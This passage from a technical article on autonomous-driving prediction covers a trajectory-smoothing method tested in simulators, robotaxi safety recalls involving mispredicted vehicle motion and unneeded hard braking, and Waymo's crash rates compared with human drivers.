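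Sun and colleagues also argue that a good measure should identify the same scenes as difficult for different planners. Annotators saw a threat from Poutine in 73% of the scenes where they saw one from RAP. The worst tenth of scenes for each planner overlapped by 56% when ranked by ADE and by 25% when ranked by the Rater Feedback Score. But annotators saw threats in 80 scenes for Poutine and 63 for RAP, so about 53% of RAP's scenes would have overlapped by chance, compared with only about 11% for the worst tenth. Relative to chance, ADE was therefore more consistent across planners than the threat labels.

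### Plans that are hard to follow

A plan can be close to the human's path and still be hard for a vehicle to follow. Suppose a plan for driving at 10 m/s has six positions, half a second apart, and the third is 0.4 m too far ahead. This adds only 7 cm to the ADE. But to pass through all six positions on time, the vehicle would have to accelerate at 1.6 m/s², brake at 3.2 m/s² and then accelerate again, all within about a second and a half.

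In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues studied this problem in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images. They first measured how far the plans of VaVAM, an end-to-end network, were from the human driver's path. The median distance was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes that VaVAM completed.

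This doesn't show that staying close to the human's path causes collisions. The harder HUGSIM scenes contain aggressive vehicles that were not in the original recording, so the human's path may lead into them. A collision also ends the episode early, which leaves less time for the vehicle to move away from the recorded path.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because it changes the plans directly. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program called ECO that smooths each plan before the vehicle follows it. ECO keeps the final position fixed and moves the ones in between to minimise

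3 · S + 8 · C + 0.05 · D

S measures how unevenly the vehicle would move. For every three successive positions p₁, p₂ and p₃, it adds |p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁|², which is zero when the positions are evenly spaced along a straight line, and it does the same for the headings. C penalises sharp turns, and D is the squared distance from the original plan. ECO also uses the vehicle's last few positions, so that the new plan continues smoothly from its current motion.

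The table shows the results on 34 scenes. The HD-Score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. "Impossible positions" are those the vehicle could reach only by exceeding the simulator's limits on acceleration, turning or sudden changes in either.

| Planner | Change in ADE | Impossible positions | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | −0.03 m | 44% before, 0% after | 23.1 before, 39.6 after |
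| UniAD | +0.03 m | 16% before, 0% after | 27.8 before, 37.3 after |

Smoothing changed the ADE of the plans by only 3 cm, and for UniAD it made the ADE slightly worse. The FDE could not change, because ECO keeps the final position. An open-loop test would therefore have shown almost no difference between the original and smoothed plans, although the driving scores rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points.

Much of VaVAM's gain probably came from greater comfort. On the full set of 185 scenes, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97 out of 100, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. The collision-avoidance score of another planner, LTF, fell from 44 to 38.

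Zhang and colleagues also tested ECO in a second simulator, AlpaSim, which doesn't score comfort. There, the share of scenes in which VaVAM caused a collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, although it left the road slightly more often. With DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 9.3% to 5.5%, and the share in which it left the road fell from 22.2% to 17.1%. These gains are smaller than the HD-Scores suggest, but they show that changes too small to matter in an open-loop test can prevent some collisions.

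ECO has no information about other agents and can't add a stop that the network did not plan. If the network plans to drive through the junction while the oncoming car turns left, ECO only gives the vehicle a smoother path to the same endpoint.

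## Prediction failures in robotaxis on public roads

Companies that run driverless taxis (robotaxis) in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a report counts as a recall even if no vehicle goes back to a workshop. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes the recall as a way to tell the public about an update the company had already begun to install.

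In four recalls between 2022 and 2025, robotaxi companies told NHTSA that their software had mispredicted another vehicle's movement. Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, issued two of the recalls, and Waymo and Amazon's Zoox issued one each.

| Crash | Injuries | Vehicles recalled | Software updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and an oncoming car, San Francisco, 3 June 2022 | two people | 80 | 6 July 2022 |
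| Cruise and an articulated bus, San Francisco, 23 March 2023 | none | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo and a towed pickup truck, Phoenix, 11 December 2023 (two contacts) | none | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Zoox and a car leaving a driveway, Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | none | 270 | 16 and 17 April 2025 |

These figures come from the recall reports, except for the injuries in the first row, which come from Gizmodo, and the absence of injuries in the second, which comes from Claims Journal (2023). The recall counts include every vehicle that ran the affected software, not just those that made the mistake.

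### Unusual vehicles

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane. When the bus slowed down, the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The planner therefore started braking too late, and the robotaxi hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, the speed Cruise gave The Robot Report.

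The rear section stayed in view and was slowing down. A forecast based only on its recent motion would probably have been better than one that also relied on the hidden front section. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The company says its corrective update prevents the same error but does not explain what the update changed.

In the Phoenix case, the tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo robotaxi was approaching from behind. The robotaxi's front left touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speeds, and neither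 robotaxi had a passenger.

Waymo blames the wrong forecast on the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, but neither of its accounts gives the path that the software expected. The software may have expected the pickup to fall in behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the robotaxi's lane. Waymo also does not describe how the update changed the forecasts.

A constant-velocity model would probably have predicted the pickup's motion well, because the pickup kept moving in the same direction at the tow truck's speed. Its direction of travel was unusual only relative to the way it faced. Most vehicles move roughly the way they face, and most buses keep both halves moving together, so a predictor that relies on these patterns will usually have a lower average error than one that ignores them. The few vehicles that break the patterns are too rare to affect that average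 much.

The second contact also shows that a software fault, unlike one driver's misjudgment, is likely to recur when another robotaxi running the same software meets the same truck.

### Drivers and robotaxis that react to each other

In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi crashed while turning left without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would turn right, directly into the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the robotaxi stopped partway through its turn. The car then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the robotaxi.

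The forecast followed the road markings, and the police considered the other driver most at fault, but the other car's speed was evidence against a right turn. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a turn with a radius of 15 m requires a sideways acceleration of 17.9²/15 ≈ 21 m/s², more than twice what tyres can usually provide on a dry road. The car would have had to slow to roughly 26 mph before turning. It could still have done so, which is a reason for the forecast to include both turning and not turning.

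The robotaxi's braking may also have influenced the other driver. The driver may have meant to go straight all along, or may have swerved out of the turn lane because the robotaxi had stopped ahead. Cruise's account fits both explanations. If the second is right, the driver might have turned right as predicted had the robotaxi not braked.

Cruise first stopped its robotaxis from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. The July update improved the predictor, including in conditions like these, and Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it.

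In Las Vegas, a car came out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would continue into the lane, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. But the driver stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi through. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, with minor damage to both vehicles, according to the company statement in Quartz.

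Zoox said in one statement that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that moves out gradually and then stops. The difference matters because a driver who creeps forward is more likely to be waiting for a gap, so a predictor should assign a substantial probability to the car stopping.

The recall report calls the forecast "inaccurately confident", so the failure was partly one of calibration. minADE, minFDE and miss rate ignore probabilities, so they would not have revealed this failure if any predicted mode had the car stopping in the right place. A planner that gave enough weight to a possible stop could have slowed down without steering towards where the car might stop.

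Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs about 23 m to stop from 40 mph but only 9 m from 25 mph, so a slower robotaxi has more room to correct its plan after a bad forecast, even if the displacement error is the same at both speeds. Zoox had halted all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later, it let them resume driving in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and it restored service everywhere once the update was in place.

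### Braking for a collision that would not have happened

Two further recalls concern robotaxis that braked hard without good reason, and prediction is only part of the explanation. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covers 1,194 vehicles, lists three possible causes: the software mispredicting the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors losing precision because that road user was so near, and the software reacting wrongly to something ahead.

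NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) gives the findings of the investigation that led to this recall. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking, which it selected by measures such as deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total is not a count of errors. It determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a group that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies eight collisions that may be related to the fault and states that the company disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. The remedy consisted of several updates to perception, prediction and planning.

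Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 after two similar crashes in April 2024, both with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, the test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic approached quickly from behind. Zoox said the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision", and the vehicle braked and was hit by the motorcycle. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions in part to Zoox vehicles, three of them with injuries. Zoox had updated its whole fleet by November 2024, and had told NHTSA that its preliminary view was that neither problem was a safety defect.

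All the injuries in these six recalls happened in crashes where the robotaxi braked hard, including the left turn in 2022. Nobody was hurt when the robotaxis failed to brake in time for the bus or the pickup. These crashes show that an unneeded stop can cause injuries, not just delay and discomfort, when someone is following closely. But the lack of injuries in the bus and pickup collisions doesn't make missed hazards the safer kind of error, because those collisions were at low speed and NHTSA opened the two braking investigations in response to reported crashes.

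The braking cases also show why errors about agents behind the ego vehicle shouldn't always get less weight. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues reasonably proposed a lower weight for pedestrians, who can't catch up with a moving car. But a motorcyclist can catch up, and a wrong forecast of the rider's path can make the ego vehicle brake in front of them.

### Later recalls

The closest later case is Avride, whose vehicles had safety monitors in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, one with a minor injury, in which Avride vehicles changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid objects in the road. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the number of incidents that led to the investigation as 21.

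The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* summarises Avride's recall of 223 vehicles. The older software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. A predictor that expected the other driver to slow down could cause this, but so could a planner that accepted gaps that were too small. This recall is therefore weaker evidence about forecasting than the four recalls in which the company blamed a forecast.

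Three other recalls involved faults that more accurate forecasts of other road users' paths would not have fixed. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns vehicles that could lose track of a person lying next to them and drive off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns robotaxis that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers vehicles that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

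### How common these failures are

The recalls show that certain forecasting errors reach public roads and contribute to crashes, but not how often such errors occur, because a wrong forecast that causes no crash rarely leads to a recall. The companies also wrote the explanations themselves, usually in a few sentences. None of the reports on the four main cases mentions ADE, FDE or any other score, so they are not evidence that the companies chose their predictors by displacement error.

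Only one of the four reports gives enough data to calculate a rate. Cruise says that the 2022 crash was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. The figure also counts only collisions, so it doesn't measure how often forecasts were wrong.

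Crash rates per mile give context for these cases. Waymo publishes its own rates, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The rates for human drivers are estimates for the same areas, based mainly on police records.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

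The rates in the first row imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo raised the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, but it uses public crash reports and lists the ones it counted, so other researchers can check the calculation.

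These rates measure the whole system on the road, including crashes that other drivers caused. They don't measure how good the predictor is, and they don't apply to Cruise or Zoox. The two contacts with the towed pickup don't count towards the injury rate because nobody was hurt. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make forecasting errors that most human drivers would avoid.

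The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 estimated for human drivers. It reports 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the estimated 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those estimated for human drivers. Some of Waymo's may have followed unneeded braking, as in the Cruise and Zoox recalls, but the total also includes drivers who ran into a Waymo vehicle that had stopped for a good reason.
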